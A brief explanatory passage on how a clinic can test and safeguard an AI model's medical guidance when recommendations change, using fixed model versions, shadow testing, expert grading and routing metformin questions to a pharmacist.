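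A clinic can reduce the conflict by keeping the model version fixed between full tests and updating only the documents it retrieves. The clinic still needs a smaller test on the changed recommendations, because models often leave out parts of a revision even when they have the text. It can also run a new model version on the same questions without showing the answers to doctors. Experts can grade the cases where the two versions disagree to see which is more accurate, but they also need to grade a random sample of the rest to check calibration.

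When a change in medical guidance is urgent, the quickest safeguard is to stop relying on the model's confidence score for that topic. After the 2016 metformin revision, for example, a clinic could have sent every question about metformin and kidney function to a pharmacist until the model passed a test on the new rule.
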